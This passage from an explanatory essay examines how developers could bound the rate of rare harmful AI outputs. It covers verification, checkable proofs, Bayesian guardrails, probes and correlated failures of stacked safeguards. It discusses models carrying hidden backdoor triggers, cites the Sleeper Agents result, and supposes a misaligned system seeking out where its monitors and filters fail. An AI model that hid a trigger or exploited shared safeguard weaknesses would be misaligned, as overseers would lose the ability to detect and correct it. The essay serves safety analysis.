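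The result is also about the worst case among models. Like the hardness results for Littlestone's dimension, it leaves open whether the models that training produces are easy to check. Yao replies that worst cases are the right concern, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for situations where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst *input* to a given model, but not to conclude that the model itself is among the hardest to verify, unless the system can also obscure its own workings.

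The other argument, from Yao, concludes that the robustly safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, so training will almost surely miss them. It defines a network as safe if its safety margin is at least some positive number, and assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. This definition and assumption conflict with the conclusion. If one network has twice the required margin, all networks with nearly the same weights also have more than the required margin, and their weights fill a region with positive volume. The proof moves the weights until the margin becomes too small, but it works only if arbitrarily small moves are enough to do this.

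In Yao's simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below 1%. The simulation uses a looser definition of safety than the theorem does, so this result doesn't refute the theorem by itself. Even if very few policies were safe, that would prove little about trained ones, because training does not pick weights at random. For example, training reliably finds weights that produce grammatical sentences, although random weights almost never do.

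Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, makes a more careful argument. It treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, both people and AI systems, exchange messages until their estimates of M objectives agree to within ε. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits proportional to at least

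M × N² × log(1/ε).

With two agents, five objectives and an ε of 1%, this expression is only about 130. The bound becomes impractically large when M or N is very large, as might happen if someone tried to write down all human values.

Rare hazards can increase D, the number of distinct situations that an objective has to cover. Fifty yes-or-no features already distinguish about 10¹⁵ situations, and every rare hazard that adds a feature doubles that number. For a narrower family of methods, in which each message can shift beliefs only by a limited amount, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to D. The extended 2025 version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* finds that the resources required can grow exponentially with D for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations that matter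 most for safety rather than try to cover all situations evenly.

This is sensible advice, but the theorems are about how hard it is to agree on objectives in the worst case, which is a different quantity from p. To bound p, people only have to agree on what counts as the harmful event. Three million independent clean tests show that p is at most one in a million on the test distribution, whether D is a thousand or 10¹⁵. A large D makes it harder to teach a model the right behaviour in every situation and harder to guess which situations a test has missed.

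### What each way out assumes

Formal verification reasons about a network's weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, it might prove that a small network never advises a pilot to turn left when another aircraft is close on the left, for all speeds and distances in a given range. Yao acknowledges that one such algorithm, Reluplex, has shown promise on specific, bounded problems.

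Such a proof requires a specification, an exact definition of the forbidden output. A proof about collisions rather than advice also requires a model of how pilots and aircraft respond. For a chat assistant, nobody has a formula that separates workable instructions for a dangerous chemical from an ordinary chemistry lesson, or a model of what readers do with such instructions. Dung and Mai (2025) add in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a system with a mathematical guarantee can still cause a catastrophe if the formal definition of safety is too narrow.

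Another approach is to have the system prove each answer correct, so that nobody has to trust the system. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two large matrices A and B. A checker can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying A and B. If C is wrong, it passes this check at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks with probability below one in a million.

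That limit holds for every input, including one with a secret trigger, because the randomness comes from the checker rather than from the choice of test inputs. It requires a task whose answers a simple procedure can check. Such a procedure can check mathematical proofs and some computer programs, but not the claim that a piece of advice will not hurt anyone. A correct answer can also be harmful, such as a working recipe for a poison.

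In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a Bayesian guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail starts with many possible explanations of how the world works, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. If the true explanation starts with weight w, the chance that its weight ever falls below 5% of w is at most 5%. The guardrail can consider every explanation whose weight is at least 5% of w and block an action if its probability of harm under any of them exceeds a set limit. With at least 95% probability, the true explanation is always among those considered, so the guardrail never allows an action whose true probability of harm exceeds the limit.

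This assumes that the prior gives the true explanation nonzero weight, since an explanation that starts at zero stays there. The guarantee becomes more restrictive as w shrinks. The guardrail has to account for explanations with a weight of one in 20,000 if w is one in a thousand, and one in 20 billion if w is one in a billion. In the second case, almost any action will look dangerous under at least one of those explanations.

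Calculating the weights exactly is impractical for a realistic set of explanations. Dung and Mai describe a later proposal from Bengio's group, Scientist AI, which would train neural networks to approximate the weights. Scientist AI could then act as a guardrail for other systems. The developer would have to show that the approximation is accurate for rare dangerous actions, and testing it only on ordinary actions would not be enough.

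Reading a model's internal activity might reveal a trigger that its answers do not. Srivastava analyses a probe that detects, with known error rates, whether the trigger is active, and proves that enough deployment samples then give an accurate estimate of harm. However, a developer needs inputs that contain the trigger to measure how often the probe misses it. The theorem also uses a very large sample size for rare harm. Estimating the rate to within one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 100 trillion samples under the theorem, even with a perfect probe, though far fewer may be enough.

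Developers can also leave p unknown and limit what one error can do. If a bank's software refuses any payment above $100 from an AI assistant and allows one payment per customer per day, no trigger can make the assistant take more than $100 from a customer in a day. This protection assumes that the assistant cannot change the software and that the small losses do not add up to a large one. If the same trigger reaches a million customers, the loss could be $100 million in a day. No such cap exists for information, because a single answer may be all that someone needs to cause harm.

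### Safeguards that fail together

Since each of these assumptions may be false, developers combine safeguards and hope that at least one will hold. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail in the same cases.

Most real combinations probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous answer in a thousand. With independent failures, both miss the same answer once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a language that neither handles well. That cause alone defeats both of them once in 10,000 cases, so the combined failure rate is about

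0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

which is 100 times higher than under independence. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly lower it.

Testing the filter and the monitor separately cannot show whether they miss the same dangerous answers. By the rule of three, if each is tested on 3,000 dangerous answers and misses none, each has a miss rate of at most about one in a thousand. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million after 6,000 tests, but this assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which the tests do not check. Establishing the same bound without that assumption would take three million tests of the pair together. A developer could instead test the monitor only on answers that the filter has missed, but if the filter misses one in a thousand, collecting 3,000 such answers by random sampling would also take about three million dangerous answers.

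A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better one to add. If the filter misses one answer in a thousand, adding the monitor that also misses a tenth of those answers brings the combined miss rate to about one in 10,000. Adding a different monitor that misses one answer in a hundred for unrelated reasons brings it to one in 100,000. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail less often.

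They compared seven alignment techniques, including RLHF, debate and Scientist AI, against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no failure rates, so it can help in choosing which safeguards to combine but doesn't provide the number needed for the calculation above.

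A hidden trigger is a shared cause of failure. The training methods that failed in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment all work on behaviour that appears during training, so a trigger absent from the training inputs can make them all fail. The bank's payment limit works whether or not anyone has seen the trigger, and fails for other reasons, such as a bug in the bank's software.
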